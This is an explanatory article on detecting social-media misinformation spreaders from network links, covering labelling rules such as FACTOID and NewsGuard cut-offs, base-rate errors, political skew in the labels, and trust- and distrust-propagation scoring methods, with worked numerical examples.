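# Detecting misinformation spreaders from social network links, and the risk of flagging people by their politics

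## What does it mean to detect a misinformation spreader from network links?

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. People can find it on social media by reading posts or by looking for accounts that share it repeatedly. Researchers call these accounts spreaders, superspreaders or supersharers, and each study defines them by its own rule. Some detection methods score each account using its network (whom it follows, whose posts it shares and which websites it links to), without analyzing what its posts say. A platform can use the scores to decide whose posts to check, label, show to fewer people or remove.

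Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter (now X) through the 2020 presidential election. Going by the study's averages, the typical spreader was a woman of about 58 who posted around 16 links to political news a day. Roughly three of those links went to fake-news sites, which look like news outlets but lack a newsroom's checks on accuracy. Three out of four of her tweets were retweets.

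The input to a link-based detector is a list of records showing, for example, that one account reshared another nine times, linked to a website twice, or follows a third account. It leaves out the claims, jokes and arguments a person would find by reading the account's timeline. Some detectors use even less information. In *Account credibility inference based on news-sharing networks*, Truong, Allen and Menczer (2022) score accounts using only reshares and shared sources, without follower lists.

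A judgment about an account is more like a forecast than a judgment about the claim in a single post, because it covers whatever the account posts next. It also covers posts that nobody has checked. About thirteen of the woman's sixteen daily political links, for example, go to sites that are not on the study's fake-news list.

### Why researchers turned to accounts

Checking posts is slow. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites figures showing that the median professional fact-check in the 2022 US midterms came out four days after the misleading narrative first appeared. Volunteers on X are quicker. They write short corrections called Community Notes, which appear under a post only once raters who usually disagree with each other have found them helpful. Laprevotte puts the average wait at 26 hours after the post, and only 9% of notes ever appear. ISD (2025), a non-profit that studies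 online extremism, found a median delay of more than 15 hours. Most views of a post come in its first few hours.

AI has so far increased the number of notes more than it has shortened the wait for them. X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025, and Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the programs helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86% within about a year. Drafts now arrive sooner too, but human raters still decide which notes appear. A note needs about ten ratings to be shown, and more than half of the undecided notes have fewer than that. Over the first seven months, AI-written notes took a median of 6.0 hours from writing to verdict, compared with 6.3 hours for human-written ones, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

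A recommendation system has to rank a new post before even a much faster fact-checker could have checked it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) therefore argues for judging the source instead. The posting account's record is also available at that moment. Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2026), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, argue for scoring accounts on similar grounds, because most moderation starts only after a user, a filter or a fact-checker has flagged a post that is already circulating.

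A small number of users share much of the misinformation on social media. In the 2016 US election, 0.1% of Twitter users shared about 80% of it, as DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022) recount in *Identification and characterization of misinformation superspreaders on social media*. Kenny Joseph, who worked on the 2016 election research, called these users "seemingly ordinary" in University at Buffalo's *On Twitter, ‘supersharers’ spread majority of fake news* (2019).

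Four years later the pattern was much the same. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 2,107 people, 0.3% of their panel, posted 80% of the tweets linking to fake-news sites. Part of this concentration arises because a minority of users writes most of what appears on Twitter. In the same panel, 11,199 people, or 1.7%, posted 80% of the ordinary political news. Fake news was therefore about five times as concentrated as other political news, a much smaller difference than the 0.3% figure alone suggests.

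A more recent figure comes from Bluesky, a Twitter-like network that opened to the public in February 2024. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025) counted links to low-credibility sources, meaning websites that a rating body scores below a set threshold. Over eight weeks, ten accounts posted 62% of these links. Those ten were 1.8% of the roughly 550 accounts that had posted any such link, so the percentage is not directly comparable with the 0.1% of all users in 2016. Still, the result suggests that a few accounts can post most of the low-credibility links on a young platform too.

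All these counts measure past behavior, but a platform needs to know who will spread misinformation next. DeVerna and colleagues ranked accounts using two months of tweets and tested the rankings on the next eight months. Two simple measures based on retweets came close to the best possible ranking.

### Accounts as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In this field the nodes are accounts and the edges are links between them, of four common types:

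- A follow link runs from an account to one it follows.
- A reshare link runs from an account to another that has reposted its content. Its weight is the number of reposts.
- A reply link joins an account to one it has answered.
- A co-posting link joins two accounts that share the same sources or post in the same place, even if they have never interacted. Its weight usually reflects how similar their sharing is.

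Researchers tend to read a reshare as an endorsement. Verdolotti and colleagues leave out replies because people often reply in order to disagree. Links based on co-posting are ambiguous for a different reason. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) points out that protest movements act in unison just as disinformation campaigns do.

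In an example with six accounts, A, B and C often link to low-credibility sources, while D, E and F do not. B has reshared A, and C has reshared both A and B. E has reshared D, and F has reshared both D and E. D once reshared C, which brings the total to seven reshare links. Other kinds of links connect the two groups more often. E follows A out of curiosity, and D has replied to A to dispute a post. A and B also have a co-posting link because they both link to the same two health websites.

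Six of the seven reshare links join accounts of the same kind. If the links were placed at random among the fifteen possible pairs, we would expect fewer than three to do so. Link-based detection depends on this tendency of linked accounts to resemble each other, which is called homophily. It is strong in real networks. Truong and colleagues measured it on a scale where 0 means that links are unrelated to credibility and 1 means that accounts link only to others of the same credibility. Their two Twitter reshare graphs scored 0.83 and 0.73. In 2016, according to PBS's *How conservative supersharers drove fake news in the 2016 election*, most fake news on Twitter circulated within a single "seedy neighborhood".

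### From posts to a flag

The work goes in six steps, and the study by Truong and colleagues shows most of them.

1. Collect posts. For one of their datasets they took tweets from three weeks of March 2020 with the hashtags #coronavirus or #covid19. They kept the account, the website behind each link and any reshare, and dropped accounts with fewer than five links.
2. Build the graph. The reshares in those tweets gave 322,208 accounts and 382,499 links. The same tweets can also yield a graph of co-posting links.
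3. Label some accounts. They averaged the scores that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites from 0 to 100, gives to the sites an account had shared. An average below 60 made it a low-credibility account. Labels like these are the ground truth, against which researchers train and score a detector.
4. Score the rest. In the six-account example, suppose nobody has labelled C and F. The crudest method is to take the share of an account's labelled neighbours that are spreaders. C has reshare links with A, B and D, so it scores two thirds. F has links with D and E and scores zero. Better methods pass scores along the links for many rounds, or turn each account's position in the graph into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar accounts.
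5. Set a threshold. Until someone picks a cut-off, the scores only rank accounts. A cut-off of one half flags C and spares F.
6. Act. Academic studies usually stop short of this step. A platform might send the flagged accounts to a human reviewer, limit their reach or suspend them.

The rule chosen in the third step can determine whether someone is labeled a spreader. The 58-year-old woman could easily average above 60 if her thirteen other daily links go to well-rated sites, and Truong and colleagues would then label her credible. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues count the volume of fake-news links, so by their rule she is among the worst spreaders in the country.

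The last step is harder when a person runs the account. Kramer, Greve and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unmasking Superspreaders* that a platform can suspend a bot with no side effects, but must weigh a person's right to free expression against the benefit of suspending them. They also want suspensions to rest on methods that people can understand, which rules out many of the more complex detectors.

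### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a detector scores 100,000 accounts, 130 of which are spreaders. That rate, 0.13%, is the share of Bluesky users in Nogara and colleagues' data who posted at least one low-credibility link, so the share who do it repeatedly must be lower. Suppose also that the detector catches 80% of the spreaders and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
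|---|---|---|---|
| Spreaders | 104 | 26 | 130 |
| Non-spreaders | 999 | 98,871 | 99,870 |
| Total | 1,103 | 98,897 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of spreaders caught, 104 out of 130, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of non-spreaders flagged, 999 out of 99,870, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are spreaders, 104 out of 1,103, or about 9%, so about ten in eleven flagged accounts are not spreaders.

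Spreaders are so rare that 1% of the other accounts is far more than 80% of the spreaders, so most of the accounts the detector flags are not spreaders. If half of the 100,000 accounts were spreaders, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of almost 99%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a whole platform. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the 999 false positives, but the detector would also miss more of the 130 spreaders.

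The fourth common measure, AUC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen spreader above a randomly chosen non-spreader, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Truong and colleagues' best method reached 0.91 on the pandemic tweets. That is a good result, but AUC takes no account of how rare spreaders are. A detector that only sorted accounts into the table's two columns would have an AUC of about 0.9, counting ties as half, and would still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The accounts Truong and colleagues tested had all shared links to rated news sites, and spreaders are probably far more common among such accounts than among all of a platform's users.

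### Two worries

All four measures compare a detector's output with labels that may be wrong. Most of these studies label accounts by the websites they link to. DeVerna and colleagues concede that a low-credibility site can publish accurate articles and a respectable site can publish inaccurate ones. This method also misses false claims posted without a link. In the X data behind *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, researchers could use website ratings to label only about 2.2% of the records, 0.82% as low-credibility and the rest as high-credibility. A high AUC shows that a detector agrees with a list of rated websites, but not how well that list identifies people who spread falsehoods.

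The other worry is that the links are a proxy for politics. People reshare those they agree with. Nogara and colleagues found five large reshare communities on Bluesky, divided by language and subject, and two consisted mainly of left-leaning political accounts. Low-credibility sharing also has a political slant in the United States, where 64% of the supersharers in the 2020 panel were registered Republicans. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) reports that on X, right-leaning outlets had much lower NewsGuard scores than left-leaning ones, among both well-connected and random users.

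If account C had never linked to a low-credibility site, and had reshared only accurate posts from A and B because it shares their politics, its score would still be two thirds and a cut-off of one half would still flag it.

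## How is an account labelled a spreader, and how often is the label wrong?

Nobody can look up which accounts are spreaders, so the ground truth for a detector depends on the rule that researchers choose.

Truong and colleagues use an average: a weighted mean NewsGuard score below 60 makes an account low-credibility.

*FACTOID* (Sakketou, Plepi and colleagues, 2022) labels Reddit users by the websites they link to. It matches each user's links against two lists, one of misinformation sites and one of real-news sites. It labels a user a misinformation spreader if they have two or more links to misinformation sites, and a "real news spreader" if they have no such links and at least one link to a real-news site.

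Other rules begin with false claims instead of websites. CounterSpread, a detector that Tommasel and Rodriguez published in 2025, relies on a majority: an account is a spreader if more than half of its posts contain claims that fact-checkers have found false. Siddique, Bewong and colleagues (2026), in *SMSD*, object that this catches people who repeat a claim in order to knock it down. They have a language model sort each post about a false claim into supporting, denying, questioning or neutral. Then they drop the neutral posts and work out a support ratio:

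support ratio = supporting posts ÷ (supporting + denying + questioning posts)

An account with a ratio above 0.5 is a spreader.

### One account under four rules

Suppose a person has posted 40 links, one per post. Of these, 37 go to ordinary news on well-rated sites. The other three go to low-rated sites and concern a single false claim, which the person endorses in two posts and debunks in the third. Suppose also that the well-rated sites all score 90 and the low-rated ones 20, that every link has equal weight, and that FACTOID's misinformation list includes the low-rated sites.

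| Rule | Calculation | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (Truong and colleagues) | (37 × 90 + 3 × 20) ÷ 40 = 84.75 | below 60 | Not a spreader |
| Listed links (Sakketou and colleagues) | 3 | 2 or more | Spreader |
| Share of posts (CounterSpread) | 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5% | more than 50% | Not a spreader |
| Support ratio (Siddique and colleagues) | 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 0.67 | above 0.5 | Spreader |

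The average is a very lenient test. With these scores, the mean would drop below 60 only if at least 18 of the 40 links went to low-rated sites.

Two links to listed sites are enough to label an account a misinformation spreader, no matter how many links to good sites it also posts. The label therefore depends partly on how much somebody posts. If each post has a 1 in 500 chance of linking to a listed site, an account with 654 posts, the average for FACTOID's real news spreaders, has about a 38% chance of making at least two such links. An account with 1,240 posts, the average for FACTOID's misinformation spreaders, has about a 71% chance.

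Sakketou and colleagues call the usual cut-off "an arbitrary number around two or three" and ask whether a link to a pseudoscience site should count as much as a link to a site with a mixed record. They also give each user a score from −3 to +3, the average factual rating of the outlets the user has shared. If the good sites in the example are rated "high" (+2) and the bad ones "low" (−2), the person would score +1.7, which is rather good, but would still be labelled a spreader in the same dataset.

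CounterSpread's label depends on which of a person's posts count toward the total. Siddique and colleagues apply its rule to FibVID, a collection of tweets about COVID-19 claims that PolitiFact and Snopes had fact-checked. FibVID's main network has only about 4.6 tweets per user, and a third of the users pass the 50% mark, which would be hard to explain if their ordinary posts counted too. If only posts about fact-checked claims count, the person with three false links and 37 ordinary ones has a share of three out of three and is labelled a spreader.

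The 37 ordinary links don't affect the support ratio either. It would be 1.0 for somebody who had approved of one false claim once and never mentioned it again. But if the person had debunked the claim twice and endorsed it once, the ratio would be 0.33, while the other three results would stay the same.

Some of this disagreement comes from the rules measuring different things. Siddique and colleagues want to know who helped spread a particular false claim, and Truong and colleagues what sort of sources a person generally relies on. A person's usual sources probably matter more to a platform deciding whose next post to check, while their part in spreading a particular claim matters more to one tracing a rumor.

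### People who share a claim to refute it

Siddique and colleagues labeled the same 24,340 FibVID users twice, first by CounterSpread's rule and then by the support ratio. The number of spreaders fell from 8,420 to 5,795, so at least 2,625 people, 31% of the original spreaders, lost the label.

After retraining on the new labels, CounterSpread's F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) dropped from 0.78 to 0.51. Its precision dropped from 0.82 to 0.44, so most of the accounts it flagged were not spreaders under the new rule.

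Siddique and colleagues attribute the drop to harder labels and a smaller share of spreaders, but the smaller share explains only a little of it. If CounterSpread had kept its old recall and false positive rate while spreaders went from 35% of users to 24%, its F1 would have fallen to roughly 0.73, assuming the test users had about the same mix as the whole dataset. Its AUC, which does not depend on the share of spreaders, also fell, from 0.85 to 0.75. The more likely explanation is that CounterSpread had been learning to find people who talk about false claims, whichever side they take.

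Mistakes in the new labels could also lower a detector's scores, because a detector cannot predict random errors. The labels come from a language model, and the paper reports no error rate for that model on these tweets. There cannot be too many random errors, because SMSD, the detector that Siddique and colleagues built, still reaches an F1 of 0.76 on the new labels. But SMSD takes the text of the tweets as input, so it may have learned some of the language model's systematic errors in judging stance along with the users' real opinions.

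The support ratio is also undefined for someone whose posts about a claim are all neutral, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Some of the 2,625 may have lost the label because they passed on a false claim without comment, rather than because they argued against it.

A rule that ignores stance risks labelling people who oppose false claims as spreaders, and these people tend to be quite influential. *Angry but Accurate* (Choi, 2026) used a language model to sort 264,737 COVID-19 posts into those that supported false claims and those that opposed them. The opposing posts tended to come from older accounts with more followers, and were modestly angrier and sadder. In Tang's *USC Researchers Discover Fake News Spreaders Have Less Followers*, the researchers warn that moderation systems that demote emotional posts could suppress people who correct false claims. Labelling both groups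 as spreaders adds to that risk, because a detector trained on those labels would treat well-connected debunkers as examples of spreaders.

### A check by hand

The best direct evidence on labeling errors comes from a small sample. For *Temporal Graph Analysis of Misinformation Spreaders in Social Media* (2022), Plepi, Sakketou and colleagues trained several detectors on FACTOID and picked out the users whom at least half of the models misclassified. They read 210 of those users' posts and found that the automatic label was wrong for about 14%.

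One post in FACTOID attacks the debunked theory that Dominion, a maker of voting machines, had ties to Venezuela, but FACTOID counts it as fake news because it links to a listed site. Another post says the Chinese Communist Party controls Google from within, but FACTOID counts it as real news because it links to a credible outlet.

With 210 posts, the true error rate for this group could plausibly be from 10% to 19%. The rate for FACTOID as a whole may well be lower, since Plepi and colleagues looked only at users the models had trouble classifying, and wrong labels are one reason for that trouble.

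Correcting the posts would have changed the label of fewer than 1% of the users. Spreaders whom the models classified correctly had about ten fake-news posts each, so losing one or two would not change their label. But those whom the models missed had fewer than four on average, and one correction could change the label of a person with exactly two.

In the same paper, the real news spreaders whom the models misclassified averaged 0.60 fake-news posts, and those they classified correctly averaged 0.29. FACTOID's published rule allows them none, so some users with a single listed link probably ended up in the real-news class.

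Posts with several links are another problem. FACTOID labels a post as misinformation if even one of its links goes to a listed site, no matter how many good sources it also links to. Plepi and colleagues would prefer to require that more than half of the links go to listed sites. They also suggest a separate class of "potential misinformation spreaders" for people near the threshold, which seems sensible, although no detector in their paper uses it.

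The hand check tested only whether posts were labelled correctly, not whether two fake-news posts should make somebody a spreader. The choice of that threshold changes the labels of far more people. The spreaders whom the models classified correctly had about 39 real-news posts and ten fake ones. With the made-up scores of 90 and 20 from the example, their average would be around 76, well within the credible range under the rule of Truong and colleagues.

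### Intent

A spreader may sincerely believe the misinformation they share, and some researchers want labels that separate these people from those who deceive on purpose. Khan, Ram and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *Behavioral Forensics in Social Networks* by observing what people do after they receive a correction.

The study used eight political news stories from 2019 that Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, had debunked. The data for each story consisted of one false tweet, one tweet refuting it, and the times at which people retweeted each. Only people who had been in a position to see both tweets were labeled. Those who shared the false tweet after receiving the refutation were "malicious", and those who shared the false tweet and later the refutation were "naive self-correctors". The "maybe malicious" group included people who shared the false tweet, received the refutation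 and then did nothing, and people who shared the refutation first and the false tweet later. "Informed sharers" shared only the refutation, and the "disengaged" shared neither.

Of 1,365,929 people, 99.75% were disengaged. The rest were 926 malicious users, 222 maybe malicious users, 1,452 self-correctors and 819 informed sharers. About 2,600 of these people shared a false tweet and would be labelled spreaders under a rule that counts any such share, although 56% of them later shared its refutation.

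The data are too limited to support the label "malicious". Twitter did not reveal who had seen a given tweet, so Khan and colleagues assumed that all of a user's followers saw it the moment it was posted. Many of the 926 may never have seen the refutation. Others may have read it and not believed it, which would make them stubborn rather than dishonest. Khan and colleagues also assume that readers can usually recognize a fact-checker's refutation as true, which is doubtful for people who distrust fact-checkers. However, they present their categories as one example of a policy, and an organization can substitute its own.

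### How politics enters the label in FACTOID

FACTOID is the clearest example of how a labeling rule can produce labels that correlate with users' politics. It labeled 91.58% of right-leaning users as misinformation spreaders, compared with 41.17% of left-leaning users.

A user's political leaning and reliability are both determined mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets for factual accuracy and political slant. Sakketou and colleagues score each outlet from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right) and average the scores of the outlets a user has shared to get the user's leaning. Someone who links twice to a site rated right-wing and factually mixed is therefore labelled a spreader, and the same two links move their leaning score to the right.

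The two lists of sites also have different entry rules. The misinformation list includes any outlet whose factual record is "mixed" or worse, or that is satire, regardless of its politics. It also includes sites from an index by the *Columbia Journalism Review*. For the real-news list, an outlet must be at least "mostly factual" and lie politically between left-center and right-center. The lists contain 1,577 misinformation sites and 571 real-news sites.

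An accurate but openly partisan outlet is therefore on neither list. Judging by these published rules, a person who shares only such outlets gets neither the good label nor the bad one and is left out of the data.

In an invented group of ten right-leaning users, five share misinformation sites, four share only accurate right-wing outlets, and one shares an accurate right-center outlet. Half of the ten are spreaders. But the four who share only accurate right-wing outlets have no label, so the dataset would show five spreaders among six users, or 83%.

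Among the users who remain, being labelled reliable takes at least one link to an outlet near the center, and that link also counts toward the average that determines the user's leaning. Reliable users will therefore tend to score closer to the middle of the scale, while spreaders can score anywhere on it. This may be why the share of spreaders in both partisan groups is higher than the 26% in the dataset as a whole.

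All of this applies to the left as well as the right, so it does not explain the gap between 41% and 92%. Sakketou and colleagues think the gap is real and not a result of how they collected the data. They cite earlier studies that found a similar link between a publisher's slant and its trustworthiness, and research on American conservatives' susceptibility to political falsehoods. The raw counts fit their view. The forum r/politics, which has no declared side, had about one fake-news post for every 21 real-news posts, while r/Conservative had one for every two. But r/Conservative's real-news count leaves out any accurate outlet to the right of right-center, so the true contrast must be at least a little smaller.

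*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) is a useful comparison because it measured the leaning and quality of news sites separately. It took each site's leaning from the registered US voters who had shared it on Twitter, and its quality from a combination of six sets of expert ratings. Quality fell as sites leaned further right, with a correlation of −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in quality. Across FACTOID's users, where one rater supplies most of both measures, the correlation was −0.45. So the slant remains when the measures are separate, but it is much smaller than 92% against 41%.

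### Satire, unrated sites and claims without links

FACTOID counts satire as misinformation, so two links to The Onion are enough for a user to be labelled a spreader. Sakketou and colleagues argue that satire is false and that its spread could do as much harm as other fake news. They also record what fraction of each user's fake-news posts were satire, so other researchers can filter out users who post satire.

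Unrated sites affect many more accounts. The pandemic tweets that Truong and colleagues collected linked to 55,539 websites, almost five times as many as the largest combined list of ratings covers. Ratings often have wide gaps outside the United States. *Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* (2024) found NewsGuard scores for 70% of the links in German tweets, 65% in French ones and 57% in Italian ones. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) matched only 40.9% of the British and American news sources in its data to a rating, although these supplied 71.6% of the search results. It left Brazil out of that part of the analysis because most Brazilian sources had no rating.

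An account's average score includes only the sites that have been rated. Suppose an account posts ten links, eight to obscure sites that make up their stories and two to a respected newspaper. If nobody has rated the obscure sites, the account gets an excellent average. Truong and colleagues guard against this with a confidence score, the fraction of an account's sites that have ratings, which would be well below one in this example. They test their detectors only on accounts with a confidence of exactly one.

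This makes the test labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier, since the remaining accounts share content only from sites prominent enough for NewsGuard to have reviewed. Truong and colleagues argue that their accuracy figures should not be biased, because NewsGuard's criteria are unrelated to their methods. This reasonably addresses the worry that the labels favor one algorithm over another, but it doesn't show that the detectors do as well on the excluded accounts, which would be the majority on a real platform.

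CounterSpread's rule and the support ratio can catch false claims posted without a link, which site ratings miss, but they depend on which claims fact-checkers chose to examine. FibVID has 772 fact-checked claims. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) describes the same dilemma for news articles, where labelling each one would be better but nobody can label tens of thousands by hand, so researchers rate the website instead.

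An account's label can also depend on when it is measured. Truong and colleagues point out that people share more unconfirmed sources when information is scarce, as it was at the start of the pandemic. An account labelled a spreader in March 2020 could be reliable on every other subject. The researchers suggest averaging an account's scores over several topics.

### How far the raters agree

Most of these labels depend on the judgment of a few organizations. NewsGuard uses nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its mistakes and separates news from opinion. Media Bias/Fact Check grades each outlet on at least ten headlines and five news stories, according to Sakketou and colleagues. That is a small sample for an outlet that publishes hundreds of stories a week.

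Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites, including NewsGuard's and Media Bias/Fact Check's, and found that the sets ranked the sites in broadly similar ways. They then combined the sets into one score for each of 11,520 sites by estimating missing ratings and applying principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that best captures what the ratings have in common.

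Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* takes a similar approach, but uses only raters that have publicly committed to non-partisanship and shown no sign of breaking that commitment. Its smallest list covers 13 sites, and its largest covers 11,519.

Even when ratings agree on the order of sites, researchers still have to choose a cut-off. Three studies applied different cut-offs to the combined ratings of Lin and colleagues, which run from 0 to 1. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) divided sites into high and low quality at 0.5. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* used 0.6. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) called sites below 0.33 "unreliable" and those from 0.33 to 0.66 "questionable". A site scoring 0.55 is therefore high-quality in the first study, below the cut-off in the second and questionable in the third.

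Researchers who use the original ratings also set different cutoffs. Truong and colleagues use a NewsGuard score of 60. *Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* counts only sites scoring 30 or below as low-credibility and leaves out those between 30 and 60. FACTOID treats a "mixed" grade from Media Bias/Fact Check as misinformation, while *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* counts only "low" and "very low" grades as unreliable.

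How much the cut-off matters depends on the sites people share. In the French, German and Italian tweets, most scores were at least 60 or at most 30, so lowering the cut-off from 60 to 40 would change few labels. On the messaging app Telegram, *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* found a median score of 0.63, so a small shift in a cut-off near 0.6 could relabel many sites and the people who link to them.

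Ordinary people's ratings generally separate high-quality news sites from low-quality ones, according to a study covered by Harvard's Nieman Lab. But nobody had yet shown that such ratings would stay reliable under organized manipulation, and vulnerability to it would be a serious weakness on a platform where people have a reason to try. The study proposes the political diversity of a site's audience as another signal of quality. It compared NewsGuard's ratings of 3,765 sites with the browsing records of 6,890 Americans.

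### Who disputes the ratings

NewsGuard's scores are politically disputed in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, accused the company of trying to suppress conservative speech. NewsGuard, represented by the free-speech group FIRE, sued the agency in February 2026. According to its complaint, *NewsGuard v. FTC* (FIRE, 2026), the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, considers the ratings biased against conservative publications. NewsGuard denies this.

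The FTC closed its investigation in April, after three large advertising agencies agreed not to collude in using ratings firms to decide where to buy ads (The Washington Times, 2026). A judge then refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, and the company appealed. The case is about whether the government may retaliate against a company for its ratings, so it will not determine whether the ratings are accurate.

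In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, Sibarium (2026) objects that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. This is a serious charge if it holds up, because a state outlet could score well on a scale based on journalistic procedure by publishing tidy corrections and clear labels, whatever it leaves out of its coverage. FIRE notes that low-scoring sites across the political spectrum have also objected.

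NewsGuard's *Why We've Just Sued the Government* defends the company's ratings by noting that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than *Daily Kos*. These pairs rule out the accusation that NewsGuard marks down every conservative outlet, but because the company picked them, it could still be biased against conservative outlets on average. The lower average score of right-leaning outlets on X does not prove such a bias, since those outlets may really be less accurate.

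The agreement that Lin and colleagues found is the best evidence against the claim that one company's politics drives the labels. If NewsGuard had a strong bias of its own, its ranking should differ clearly from the others, and it does not. But the raters could still share a bias, because they judge outlets by similar standards of good journalism and their lists are not fully independent. The *Columbia Journalism Review* index that FACTOID uses, for example, began as a merger of older lists, which its curators then checked against PolitiFact and Snopes.

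## How can follows, reshares and shared sources reveal a spreader?

The simplest link-based score is the share of an account's labelled neighbours that are spreaders. It does not reflect which account reshared which, and it cannot be calculated for an account with no labelled neighbours. Truong and colleagues compared twelve methods intended to improve on it, six based on reshares and six based on the websites that accounts link to.

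The tests used the pandemic tweets from March 2020, and tweets and Facebook posts about the US midterm elections from October and November 2022. The Facebook data do not include reshares, so only the website-based methods could run on them.

### Trust

PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages, gives a page a high score when other high-scoring pages link to it. Spammers found ways to exploit such rankings. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* that experts check a small set of pages by hand and that the good ones then pass trust along their links. This relies on good sites seldom linking to spam, as *Topical TrustRank* explains.

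Truong and colleagues apply the same idea to people by treating a reshare as a sign of trust. Write r(j, i) for the number of times account j has reshared account i, made(j) for all the reshares j has made, and N for the number of accounts. Everybody starts with equal trust, and a computer repeats this update until the scores stop changing:

trust(i) = (1 − α) × Σⱼ [r(j, i) ÷ made(j)] × trust(j) + α ÷ N

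The symbol Σⱼ means "add up over all accounts j". In each round, an account passes part of its trust to the accounts it reshares, in proportion to how often it reshares each one. The rest, a share set by α, is split equally among all accounts.

A personalized version gives that remaining part only to accounts already known to be credible. In the researchers' adaptation of TrustRank, the seeds are the accounts with the highest trust under the formula above. Seeds known to be credible start at 1, seeds known not to be credible start at 0, and all other accounts start at one half.

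### Distrust

LoCred, short for low-credibility account estimation, works in the opposite direction, starting from known low-credibility accounts and spreading distrust to the people who reshare them. Truong and colleagues did not want to assume that people have good judgment. They argue that someone who reshares a lot might simply be gullible and should be distrusted even if they mean no harm.

distrust(i) = (1 − α) × Σⱼ [r(i, j) ÷ received(j)] × distrust(j) + α × start(i)

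Here received(j) is the total number of reshares j has received. If there are two known low-credibility accounts, start(i) is one half for each of them and zero for every other account.

Suppose the network contains only accounts A to E from the six-account example, and its links have weights. B has reshared A once. C has reshared A three times and B twice. D has reshared C once, and E has reshared D four times. A and B are the known low-credibility accounts, and α is 0.85, the value in the paper. Each account then passes on 15% of its score.

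A has received four reshares, one from B and three from C, so B gets a quarter of what A passes on and C gets three quarters. B has received reshares only from C, so C gets everything that B passes on.

| Account | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 | 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.15 × (¼ × 0.5) + 0.425 = 0.444 | 0.15 × (¼ × 0.425) + 0.425 = 0.441 |
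| C | 0 | 0.15 × (¾ × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.131 | 0.15 × (¾ × 0.425 + 0.444) = 0.114 |
| D | 0 | 0.15 × 0 = 0 | 0.15 × 0.131 = 0.020 |
| E | 0 | 0.15 × 0 = 0 | 0.15 × 0 = 0 |

Distrust reaches E in the third step. The scores settle at about 0.114 for C, 0.017 for D and 0.003 for E, so C is the most suspicious of the three unlabelled accounts.

Most people who use PageRank let 85% of the score flow along the links, so the paper may have described α backwards. With that setting, C, D and E would stay in the same order, but their scores would settle at 0.125, 0.106 and 0.090. D and E would look almost as bad as C, although neither has reshared A or B.

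D's score comes from a single reshare. D is the only account that has reshared C, so it receives all the distrust C passes on. If a thousand other accounts had also reshared C once, D would get about a thousandth as much. D could reshare reliable newspapers 500 times without changing its score, because the formula divides by the number of reshares C received, not the number D made.

A fifth method, Reputation Scaling, multiplies an account's trust by one minus its distrust.

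### Accounts and sources

CoCred, short for co-sharing network-based credibility, uses a graph that joins accounts to the websites they link to. An account looks worse if it links to bad sites, and a site looks worse if bad accounts link to it. With n(i, j) for the number of links account i has posted to site j, the two updates are:

account(i) = (1 − α) × Σⱼ [n(i, j) ÷ all links by i] × site(j) + α × start(i)

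site(j) = (1 − β) × Σᵢ [n(i, j) ÷ all links to j] × account(i) + β × start(j)

The first sum averages the scores of the sites an account links to, and the second averages the scores of the accounts that link to a site. Accounts with known labels keep them throughout, apart from a rescaling after each round. That is the main difference from Co-HITS, BGRM and BiRank, three older algorithms in the comparison that also update the labelled accounts. HITS, the fifth algorithm that works on this graph, uses no labels.

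Suppose a known low-credibility account has linked to a health site three times, and a known credible account has linked to a newspaper three times. A new account has linked to the health site twice and to the newspaper once. If the low-credibility account is scored 1 and the credible account 0, and α, β and the rescaling are ignored, the new account settles at about 0.62, the health site at 0.85 and the newspaper at 0.15. The newspaper scores above 0 only because the new account links to it.

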